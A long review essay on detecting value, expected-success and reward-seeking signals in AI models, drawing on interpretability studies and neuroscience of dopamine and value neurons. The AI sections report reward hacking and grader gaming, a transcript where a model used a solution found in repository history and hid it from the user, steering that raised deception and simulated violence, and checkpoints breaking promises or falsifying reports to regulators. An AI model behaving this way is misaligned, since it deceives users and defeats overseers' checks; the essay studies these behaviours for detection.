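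Success rates ranged from 12% on a task with two moka pots to 80% on one with a book, so a classifier could beat chance just by recognising the task. Some features were more specific. One was strongly active when the robot hovered almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move, and 29 of the 30 attempts where it was most active failed. That feature may represent being stuck, which predicts failure, rather than an estimate of how likely failure is.

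In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a failure alarm from features named for such specific facts, like "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it still fit the feature on new attempts. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the alarm can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. On the robot policy π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and with half the false alarms. The alarm was trained on frames recorded after things had started to go wrong, which makes its task easier than predicting failure in advance.

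The researchers also set single features in OpenVLA to high values. For 12 of 14 features named after motions, the share of steps in which the arm moved as named rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. The policy therefore uses the motion features to control the arm. But the researchers calculated the failure score outside the policy by adding up many features, and nothing suggests that the robot uses the total.

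### Telling expected success apart from confidence, difficulty and wanting to succeed

A probe that predicts success could be detecting difficulty, confidence, or expected success, which are usually correlated. Difficulty is a property of the question, while confidence here concerns whether the current answer is right. Expected success is the chance that the model will end up with a right answer after any further corrections. Researchers can separate the three by varying one at a time.

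| Change | Difficulty of the question | Confidence in the current answer | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes a fatal error without noticing | Same | Same | Falls |
| The model gets room to revise a doubtful draft | Same | Same | Rises |
| The question becomes harder, but the prompt includes a correct partial solution | Rises | Depends on the solution | Can stay the same |

Repeated completions would confirm the last column in each case. The probe's output should track that column within a single question too, where question length and topic are fixed and can't explain the match.

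Expecting to succeed is different from wanting to succeed. A model facing a very hard problem and a model instructed to answer an easy one wrongly both have a low chance of giving the correct answer, so an accurate probe would give both a low reading. If an experimenter then offers each a reliable calculator or a useful hint, and only the first model uses it to get the right answer, the two differ in what they pursue, even though their expected success was the same. If a signal stays high while the second model gives wrong answers as instructed, it tracks how well the model is meeting its aim rather than whether the answer is correct.

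*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* argues that language models have a signal of this more general kind. The researchers trained models in a maze where some neutral symbols brought reward and others punishment, then extracted a direction in the activations for each kind of symbol. The two directions were almost opposite. Steering towards punishment made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty, even when they had never been trained in the maze. Because the direction affects so many behaviours at once, it could represent mood words, doubt or failure as easily as progress towards a goal.

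A more specific intervention would give the model two half-finished solutions with the same measured chance of success and the same reward for completion. The experimenter would raise the supposed value signal while the model reads one of them, then ask it to choose which to continue. If the model reliably chose the one with the raised signal, the signal would be guiding its choice. If the only effect were that the model checked its work less, the signal would be acting more like confidence. Xu and colleagues leave targeted steering of their value neurons to future work.

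## Reward-model scores and expected approval inside language models

A language model may expect to get a question wrong and still expect a good mark, because whoever judges the answer can make mistakes. Expected approval is therefore different from expected success. A language model trained against an explicit reward model never has to output the reward model's scores, but it might predict them internally and use the prediction to decide what to write. The implicit reward can't show whether the language model does this.

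### Testing a policy for a predicted score

To look for a prediction of the reward model's score inside a policy, a researcher collects responses, scores each one with the reward model, and fits a linear probe to predict the scores from the policy's activations.

If a linear probe accurately predicts reward-model scores from a policy's activations, that is weak evidence that the policy computes those scores itself. Explicit reward models typically compute their scores with a linear layer too, and the reward model and the policy often started from the same pretrained model, so the researcher may just have trained a second reward model.

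Researchers therefore have to fit the same probe to the model from before the feedback training. If the probe explains 60% of the variation in scores after that training and 57% before, nearly all the information it uses, such as whether a response is polite or correct, was already in the activations.

Known mistakes in the reward model allow a stricter test. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the researcher can fit the probe on responses of equal length and then apply it to padded ones. If the policy combines everything into a single predicted score, the probe should give a higher reading for the padded responses, even though length didn't vary in its training data. Finding such mistakes requires studying the reward model itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines which tokens reward models score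 highest and lowest, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the reward model.

The last step is to remove the probe's direction and compare the drop in the policy's scores with the drop from removing a random direction. Even if the first drop is larger, the direction might represent how polite the text is rather than a prediction of how someone will rate that politeness.

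### Learned feedback patterns

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, on models with between 70 million and about 2 billion parameters. Their "learned feedback patterns" are activation changes that feedback training causes and that help the model do better on the training task.

In the first task, models continued film reviews and got rewards for positive language. The rewards were based on VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. Each reward was the sum of the ratings of the words in the text, divided by 5 and limited to between −10 and 10. A text whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would earn 1.2.

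After PPO training, the researchers picked the five layers whose weights had changed most and trained sparse autoencoders on them. They made positive, neutral and negative versions of each review by swapping one word, and measured how far the activations for the positive and negative versions were from those for the neutral one. They then trained a linear probe to predict these distances from the sparse features, with a minus sign for the negative versions. If "great" was 3 units from "okay" and "awful" was 2 units away, the targets were 3 and −2. They compared the probe's rescaled predictions with VADER's ratings.

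The match was poor. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.093 for the best of three models and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. Ignoring ties, 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It did better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative words correctly. It rated "precious", for example, −0.81 instead of 2.7.

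Errors were larger for words the trained model seldom wrote, so Marks and colleagues suggest the models hadn't learned the finer differences in reward. The probe's targets may also explain some of the error. Distance from "okay" measures any difference in the activations, including differences unrelated to sentiment, and the experimenters supplied the plus or minus sign themselves.

In two further tasks, the researchers used DPO to train models either to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. Probes then classified whether a text was the kind that the feedback favoured, with at least 99.8% accuracy. Both tasks contrasted more and less harmful rewrites of the same kind of text, with the labels swapped for the toxic models. Any network that can tell toxic text from harmless text should therefore support a near-perfect probe in either direction, and the models could probably do that before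 they received any feedback. The accuracy would be much more informative alongside the same measurement on the starting models.

The ablation results are also modest. GPT-4 picked out the sparse features whose descriptions seemed relevant to the film-review task. Switching them off lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and left it at 1.43 in the third. A model needs features for sentiment to write a positive review, whether or not it predicts a score. Marks and colleagues also note that their method doesn't explain how the features interact to produce the feedback signal.

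### A model taught to exploit reward-model biases

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) comes closer to a known case of predicted approval, because it studies a model that the researchers deliberately built this way. They taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never reinforced. Its behaviour therefore depended on what it had learned about what reward models rate highly, not just on separately rewarded habits.

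Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Sparse autoencoder features can therefore help people find this kind of knowledge when a model has it and acts on it. The researchers had written the relevant beliefs into the training documents, so ordinary feedback training may not produce anything as clear.

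### Utilities decoded from choices

A model's own preferences might reveal its goals better than its predictions about raters do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks language models to choose between outcomes and tests whether the choices fit a consistent set of scores, or utilities, much as Elo scores summarised the maze agents' choices. It reports that the choices become more coherent as models grow more capable. It also trains linear probes to predict the utilities from activations, and finds that the probes predict them better in larger models.

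Consistent scores don't always mean consistent preferences, though. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, a researcher who asks each question in both orders and averages the answers will find that every option wins half the time, and will conclude that the model is consistently indifferent. A less extreme model might choose A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average of 60% looks like a mild preference for A, but the order of the options affects the choice more than their content does. Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it would have said it had none. Reporting how often the answers agree across orders and wordings, and letting the model decline to choose, would reveal both problems.

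Even stable utilities could have several sources. Feedback training rewards a model for stating preferences that raters like, so its choices may reflect accurate predictions of what raters want to hear. A probe might also pick up how pleasant an outcome sounds. One test is to have the model predict the choices of a judge with very different tastes. If the probe's output changes to match the judge's tastes, the probe reads whichever preferences the model is currently representing, as the temporal-difference features in Llama did when it predicted another agent's moves. If the output stays the same, the probe could be reading the model's own preference or a fixed property of the text.

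### Signs of a grader in the activations

Most recent work tests whether the model represents that it will be graded, which is simpler than representing a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for such representations across tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded activations at 50 random tokens in each episode and used a natural language autoencoder to translate them into short written descriptions. A classifier then judged whether each description was about a grader or a marking scheme.

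In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions mentioned grading although neither the prompt nor the model's own text did. A second classifier looked for episodes in which the model seemed to be aware of grading and adapting its behaviour to game the grader. It flagged 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt had mentioned grading.

The true rates could be higher or lower. If a grader shows up in the activations at 1% of tokens, 50 independent samples would miss it about 60% of the time. The tool that writes the descriptions can also produce false ones, which could inflate the measured rates, and Anthropic doesn't yet trust the method to give precise rates.

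Anthropic's later analysis of Claude Mythos 5 added a check that doesn't depend on written descriptions. It used a different version of the model from the one released, and concentrated on coding tasks. The researchers took the model's activations $h$ at the end of a plain prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and at the end of a version that added that the code would be graded. The difference between the two gives a direction for grading. For each token $t$ in a training episode, they calculated

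$$\text{score}_t = \cos\big(h_t - \bar h,\; h_{\text{graded}} - h_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations they collected. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated.

Episodes whose written descriptions indicated grader awareness also scored higher on this measure. Awareness was more common in tasks that Anthropic considered at high risk of grader exploitation, and it increased in those tasks during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness, perhaps because the concept combines simpler ones, or because the researchers' method of interpreting features wasn't good enough.

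In one Mythos 5 transcript, the model worked in a code repository whose history contained the finished solution. It recognised in its written reasoning that the task was graded, used the solution, and then gave the user a report that left this out. The decoded descriptions included reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice rather than an attempt to match the grader. The example is suggestive, but a reader could have learned much of this from the visible text alone.

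A model's activations and its text often support different conclusions about individual cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish evaluation from real use, then compared their scores with how clearly each model said that it was being tested, on 1,000 prompts with three responses each. Both signals tended to strengthen after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. But the model didn't necessarily mention a test when the probe scored a prompt as evaluation-like. Written reasoning may also become less informative, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning.

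### Knowing what a rater wants without acting on it

A language model trained on human writing learns a lot about what people like. To predict how a strict teacher would mark an essay, it has to represent the teacher's approval, and a probe should be able to find that representation. The same representation might be active when the model writes its own essay. It could then be guiding the writing, or it could just encode a fact about the world without affecting what the model writes.

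Under OpenAI's definition, a reward-seeking model must represent its grader and condition its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Probes can provide evidence only that the model represents its grader. Showing that its behaviour depends on this belief requires an intervention on the representation or the belief, ideally where approval conflicts with something else the model is supposed to do.

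Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from its directions for grader awareness in coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, point out its own good conduct, or announce that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the researchers used the direction that referred most specifically to exploiting a grader. As a control, they steered with a meaningless direction, taken from the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

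So a representation of the grader affects what this model writes. The effects were mainly on presentation, and the researchers didn't notice the model choosing different solutions. They also didn't steer towards grader awareness to see whether exploitation increased. Grader awareness was low in records of real use inside the company. Making training prompts look more like real use greatly reduced some of the same habits but reduced awareness only slightly, so other cues must also trigger those habits.

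Suppressing the sense of being tested had more worrying effects in separate experiments on 200 simulated scenarios. In Opus 4.8, steering against any of three related directions increased misaligned behaviour, including deception. However, the steering also made the output worse, and control directions had similar but weaker effects. In Mythos 5, only a direction based on behaving differently when observed had a clear effect. The model often still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in its final answer. Anthropic suggests that expecting a test may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

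### Who grades, and what they reward

Changing a model's beliefs about who grades it can change several of its behaviors at once. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* derived a direction from 270 pairs of prompts, in which either a script or a person would judge the answer, and added it to the activations of Qwen3.6-27B. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to commit violence in a text-based game and in a simulated office scenario where it could have someone killed. Steering towards the person generally had the opposite effect.

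Some of the results are consistent with the model adjusting its answers to what it expects will score well. With the direction pointing towards the script, it more often gave answers it knew to be false on a truthfulness test. In some of these cases, it reasoned that it knew the correct answer but that trivia tests often reward the common misconception.

The violence is harder to explain this way, because there's no obvious reason why a script would reward it. The researchers think the steering may bring out a different persona, perhaps one that treats the situation as a game to exploit. The pattern also didn't hold on a set of impossible coding tasks, where steering towards the human grader produced more cheating, although the model usually explained openly what it had done.

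A commenter pointed out that the prompts changed both who graded an answer and what the grader rewarded, since the script checked correctness while the person judged overall quality. The commenter built a separate direction for each factor. The original direction had a cosine of 0.66 with the direction for who grades and 0.76 with the direction for what they reward, but no similarity to a direction for merely mentioning grading. The table shows the effects of subtracting or adding each direction at the higher of two strengths. The last columns give the difference between an answer's score under the stated grading rule and its general quality.

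| Direction | Killing, subtracted | Killing, added | Score gap, subtracted | Score gap, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 84% | 5 | 32 |
| Script or person only | 32% | 74% | 8 | 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% | 92% | 11 | 16 |
| Random | 54% | 36% | 17 | 14 |

The score gap seems to depend mainly on who grades, while both parts affect the killing rate. But at the lower strength, adding or subtracting the direction for who grades left the killing rate at 72%. In another scenario, the model leaked secrets 94% of the time when the random direction was subtracted and 48% when it was added, so a large change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the direction's meaning caused it.

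### Setting the grader against a promise

The strongest evidence that a model acts on expected approval comes from changing its beliefs instead of its activations. Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on opposite accounts of what a grader rewards. They developed this contrastive method after a simpler test, which changed only one party's preference, failed. Models they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership also responded to documents describing the preferences of EU law, because the models inferred that the leadership would agree with the law. A model could similarly follow a grader's preference because it treats that preference as a clue to what users want. Giving the grader and the user or developer opposite preferences removes that explanation.

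The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. It identified the right target in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The starting model had already favoured the grader, and the training weakened this tendency without reversing it.

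They then applied the method to the test where finishing a task requires breaking a promise. One copy of each o3 checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
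| Late | 87% | 9% |

To compare gaps fairly when some rates are close to 0 or 100%, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* generally uses log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

With these rounded rates, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, in which the agent could falsify reports to regulators.

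Believing that the grader rewards completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, but believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated promise-breaking. The late checkpoint was therefore already inclined to break the promise. In the early checkpoint, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

A model can also get around the test by working out what the experimenters want. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users preferred because it thought graders would reward that choice. The behavioural measure would count this as loyalty to users, even though the model was reasoning about the grader. If its reasoning hadn't been visible, a reading of its activations might have been the only sign of this. To confirm that reading, the researchers could suppress the grader representation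 during the choice and see whether the model still sided with the users.

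## What the search for value signals in the brain teaches

Neuroscientists have looked for value estimates in brains for decades, and their usual method resembles a linear probe. They record neurons while an animal makes choices, infer from the choices how much the animal values each option, and look for neurons whose activity correlates with that estimate. Some of the neurons found this way may have nothing to do with value, often for reasons that also apply to artificial networks.

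### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine neurons are cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these cells signal the temporal-difference error. The cells fired when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

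The corridor example gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and the cue raises the value estimate to 8.1. The cue comes at random times, so the estimate just before it is about 0. Before learning, the only error is +10, when the juice arrives. After learning, the error at the cue is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 0 = 7.29, and the error at the juice is 0. Leaving out the juice then gives an error of −10, as removing the coin did.

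At the cue, the error is almost as large as the value estimate, so a recording from that moment alone could confuse the two. A step later they are easy to tell apart, because the value estimate has risen to 9 and the error is 0. Real recordings aren't always so clear, because dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, much as a value estimate would. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) connects these ramps to the timing of events in the animal's environment.

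The prediction-error theory still has good support. *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (2026) followed a human brain response to good news and found that it moved from the feedback to the cue as people learned, which the theory predicts.

In 2022, however, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine supports learning that works backwards from the reward. When juice arrives, the brain works out which cues came before it more often than chance would explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports a result that favours this view. In the usual prediction-error models, each pairing of cue and reward corrects a fixed fraction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mouse that gets a reward every minute would complete 99.8% of its learning in an hour, and a mouse that gets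 one every ten minutes would complete 47%. But in the experiments, the amount mice learned from each pairing increased in proportion to the time between rewards, so the two mice should learn about the same amount in an hour.

A prediction-error model could match this by raising its learning rate in proportion to the gap, but its equations don't explain why it should. The retrospective model does, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the loss of memories. After almost thirty years, researchers still disagree about what the best-known reward signal in the brain computes. That is a reason for caution about the "dopamine neurons" in language models, which were named on the basis of far fewer experiments.

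### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Prediction errors help an animal learn, but choosing between two options may require a value for each. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons that seemed to encode such values in monkeys choosing between juices. In a typical case, a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple might choose one unit of grape over three units of apple half the time, which means it values one unit of grape as much as three of apple (Harvard University, 2007).

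In later experiments, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve to the monkey's choices. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, the probability of choosing juice B is

$$P(B) = \Phi\big(a_0 + a_1 \log(q_B/q_A)\big), \qquad \rho = e^{-a_0/a_1}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The exchange rate $\rho$ is the ratio at which the monkey is indifferent, and $a_1$ measures how consistent its choices are. If $\rho = 3$ and $a_1 = 4$, a monkey offered four units of apple or one of grape takes the apple about 88% of the time. If $a_1$ falls to 2, it takes the apple only 72% of the time, even though the exchange rate hasn't changed.

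The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types. Some followed the value of one juice on offer, some followed the value of the chosen juice, and some showed only which juice the monkey chose. For an offer of four units of apple or one of grape, a neuron for the value of apple would signal 4 whichever juice the monkey chose. A chosen-value neuron would signal 4 if the monkey took the apple and 3 if it took the grape. These signals did not depend on which side of the screen each juice was on or which way the monkey had to look to get it.

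The signals also changed with the monkeys' tastes. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes monkeys that kept drinking a mixture of blackcurrant and grape juice. They gradually gave up less blackcurrant for the same amount of grape, and the neurons' responses shifted to match.

A neuron's firing rate alone is not enough to determine a value, because the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 20 times a second. If the offers in one session are worth 0 to 3 units, 10 spikes a second means 1.5. If the offers in the next session are worth 0 to 10 units, the same rate means 5. According to WashU Medicine, a neuron that follows the value of grape juice in one session may also switch to following the value of kiwi punch in the next. A probe fitted to the first session would therefore give wrong values in the second.

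### Value, attention and importance

A monkey probably also pays more attention to a large offer than to a small one. John Maunsell pointed out in 2004 that many experiments on reward can't separate the effects of value from those of attention. Including bad outcomes can help, because a value signal should rise for juice and fall for something unpleasant, while a signal of importance should rise for both.

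*Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* (2022) shows why it matters to test punishments as well as rewards. The researchers recorded VIP neurons, which quieten other inhibitory neurons, in dozens of regions of the cortex while mice learned to tell sounds apart. Both reward and punishment quickly activated most of these neurons. If the researchers had used only rewards, they would have seemed to find a reward signal all over the cortex. Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, also used both rewards and punishments to separate value from salience in people.

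Salience doesn't explain every widespread signal, though. In one brain-imaging experiment, people played matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. The researchers could decode people's choices from only a limited set of brain structures, but they could decode wins and losses from nearly every structure, and many of the patterns didn't fit salience. One likely reason these signals are so widespread is that every region can use feedback to improve its own work. The study of VIP neurons suggests that these cells help local circuits do this. Finding reward information in a brain region or a layer of an artificial network is therefore weak evidence that the region or layer compares options.

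### How unrelated neurons can pass as value neurons

Slow drift causes a different problem, which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein measured in detail in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018). They examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, encode action values. In the usual experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. Researchers fit a Q-learning model to the choices to estimate the two action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, on every trial. They call a neuron an action-value neuron if its firing has a statistically significant relationship with exactly one of these estimates.

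Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to neurons unrelated to the task. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and they paired real recordings from other experiments with action values from a simulated task. In the table, chance alone should give just under 10%.

| Neurons tested | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding an action value | 42% |
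| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats in a different learning task | 43% |

The random neurons passed as often as the real ones. The test assumes that trials are independent, but firing rates and action values both change slowly. If each rises and falls only a few times in a session, they can easily correlate by chance, and 170 trials may contain only a handful of independent observations. Adding trials doesn't help, because a smaller effect then counts as significant while the drift remains. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall.

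Their remedy compares a neuron with the wrong sessions. If $t_{ij}$ measures how strongly a neuron from session $i$ is related to the action values from session $j$, the neuron passes only if

$$|t_{ii}| > |t_{ij}| \ \text{ for at least 95\% of sessions } j$$

If a neuron's activity merely drifts, it should match action values from other days about as well as those from its own. A test based on this comparison cut the share of random neurons misclassified as action-value neurons to about 10%, the rate expected by chance, and still detected 29% of the simulated action-value neurons. A strict version of the usual analysis, using action values from the rats' own task, had classified 32% of the recordings from the rats' basal ganglia as action-value neurons. Only 3.6% passed the comparison with other sessions. The new test is less sensitive, but probably not by enough to explain such a large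 fall.

That data came from one group's recordings, mostly from the lower striatum and a neighbouring area, so it doesn't settle the question for the whole brain. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) accepts that slow drift makes action-value neurons hard to identify, but argues that action-value signals are robust and spread across several areas.

### Choosing without computing values

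A neuron can be closely involved in the choice and still be misclassified. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no action values, only one number $W$ that sets how likely it is to choose action 1:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}}, \qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,(2R-1)(a-P)$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the learner gets a reward and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.17$ and $W = 0$, choosing action 1 raises $W$ by 0.085 if the learner gets a reward and lowers it by the same amount if not. The learner comes to prefer the better action without estimating how much reward either action brings.

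You can still fit a Q-learning model to this learner's choices and get plausible values for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. When simulated neurons encoded only the probability $P$, the usual test classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability depends on the difference between the fitted values, so it's related to both of them, with opposite signs. But firing is noisy, and often only one of the two relationships reaches significance. The test then treats the undetected relationship as if it didn't exist.

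Using the sum and difference of the two action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, works better. If the two values vary equally, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that encodes the choice probability should follow only the difference, one that encodes the overall value of the situation should follow only the sum, and an action-value neuron should follow both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein combined this test with an experiment that randomly mixed the reward probabilities from trial to trial, which removes the problem of drift. The combined test identified 32% of the simulated action-value neurons as action-value neurons, but only 5% of the choice-probability neurons.

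*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites an experiment that suggests people sometimes learn which option to choose without learning its value. Participants learned which of two options gave rewards more often, and which of another two gave punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to take the punishing option, even though it could never give a reward. A learner would do this if it had stored "usually pick this one" and "usually avoid that one", but not if it had stored values on a common scale. Such preferences can mislead when options from different pairs are compared, and a language model's implicit reward has the same limitation when a researcher compares answers to different prompts.

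### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge's research on rats shows that the motivation to seek a reward can also be separated from the pleasure of receiving it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve without help, but they still lick their lips as other rats do when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Berridge calls the motivation "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

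Hayden and Niv note that a value inferred from choices measures only wanting, not liking. The distinction matters for artificial agents even if nobody supposes that they feel pleasure. A signal that draws an agent towards a coin and a signal that evaluates the coin once the agent has it could be in different parts of the network, so a researcher who records activity only during the approach may find just one of them.

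### Do brains compute value at all?

Hayden and Niv go further and argue that brains don't normally represent economic value, which is a single number for how much something is worth, on a scale that applies to apples, oranges and cars alike. They accept that the brain may be able to compute such a number when it has to, but doubt that it makes most choices this way.

One argument against the idea that the brain computes values is that people can choose well without doing so. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, and look at the size only if the rents are similar. In experiments where people have to uncover information about their options, they tend to compare the options one feature at a time instead of adding up everything about the first before moving on to the second. Bees choosing a new hive don't need a complete valuation either. A scout checks only three or four of the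 roughly 20 features that matter, and the decision depends mostly on which site attracts followers fastest. An observer would find signals correlated with the quality of each site, though no bee has calculated it.

Hayden and Niv also disagree with Padoa-Schioppa and Cai about what the orbitofrontal recordings mean. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was the better option A, and strongly when it was the worse option C. Hayden and Niv see this as a signal of preference, which would have to come after the options are compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai see it as a value signal that has adapted to the range of values on offer, and point to their finding that the neurons' response to one juice doesn't depend on which other juice is available. Both readings fit the early experiment. Hayden and Niv also raise a wider objection that is harder to answer,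 which is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will be correlated with value, and there is no independent measure of value to check against.

They propose a test to distinguish neurons that encode value from neurons that only label each option. If neurons encode value, their response to two 0.1 ml offers of juice presented together should match their response to a single 0.2 ml offer, even though the animal has never seen that combination. Nobody had run this test as of their paper.

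### What happens when researchers stimulate the neurons

The best reply to Hayden and Niv comes from experiments that change the neurons' activity. Ballesta and colleagues had already stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex with small electric currents while monkeys chose between two juices shown one after the other. Their theory predicts that stimulation will bias the monkey towards the juice with the wider range of values in that session. The neurons for the two juices are mixed together, so the current should add about the same number of spikes to both groups. But because of range adaptation, each extra spike adds more value for the juice with the wider range. If 20 spikes a second cover 3 units of value for one juice and 10 for the other, two extra spikes a second add 0.3 units to the first and 1 unit to the second.

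This happened, and an explanation based on attention or on labels for each juice wouldn't obviously predict it. The strongest current, 125 microamps, also made choices less consistent when it was applied during the second offer. This current may have disrupted the comparison, but one that strong can also affect nearby fibres that connect other brain regions.

Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2022 with only 5 to 15 microamps of current. Stimulation during the second offer made the monkeys' choices less consistent without shifting the exchange rate between the juices. Consistency didn't change when the current was applied during the first offer, before there was anything to compare. The monkeys didn't make more errors, respond more slowly or fall back on habits such as always looking to one side. The results suggest that this part of the brain helps compare the offers.

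These results make it hard to argue that the signals are only a by-product of choosing. They don't show that the brain uses a common currency for everything. The monkeys had trained on a task that consists of trading amounts of one juice against another, so we would expect to find value signals in it even if brains compute values only when they have to.

Studies of people and animals with this region damaged or switched off have had mixed results. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with damage there were more likely to make circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). When researchers switched off the orbitofrontal cortex in mice, the mice tended to repeat their last choice or lick on one side. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no such effect in rats, while *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*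 (2023) found that rats needed both this region and part of the striatum. These results may not contradict each other, because the animals, tasks and exact locations differ. The dispute is still open, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) treats value as one of several theories of the region.

### Checks for artificial networks

Researchers can use most of these tests to check a claimed value signal in an artificial network. The easiest is probably the comparison with the wrong sessions, which here means pairing the activations from each episode with the value estimates from other episodes, matched step by step. If the supposed signal fits those estimates nearly as well as those from its own episode, it may only track how far the agent has got. In a language model, the other episodes should be attempts at the same problem, which also controls for difficulty.

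A second comparison uses activations from an unrelated network, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did with recordings from a rat's auditory cortex. If a search through thousands of features also finds a good match for value in a network never trained on the task, the match in the original network is very weak evidence that it represents value. This comparison would be worth trying wherever researchers pick the best feature out of a large number, as they did for the temporal-difference features in Llama.

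A test that separates value from importance needs bad outcomes as well as good ones. In CoinRun, a value feature should respond in opposite ways to a coin and a buzzsaw. Koch and colleagues found that some features in Hilton's agent responded to both, as one would expect of features for important objects. The additivity test also applies to agents. If an agent has trained with coins worth 5 and coins worth 10, but never with two coins at once, two 5-point coins in quick succession should produce nearly the same value estimate as one 10-point coin.

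Researchers who infer values from behaviour should also run their analysis on an agent that computes no values, such as the learner with the single number $W$. If a Q-learning model fits that agent's choices as well as it fits a language model's, the good fit isn't evidence that the language model computes action values.

Interventions are most informative when they start small and test a specific prediction. Raising a real value signal slightly while the agent considers one option should shift its exchange rate towards that option and leave its choices about as consistent as before. A large change may just break something. Xu and colleagues zeroed the "value neurons" in one layer of a language model, and its accuracy on maths problems fell to 1.2%. That result looked more like the effect of a 125-microamp current than of a 25-microamp one.

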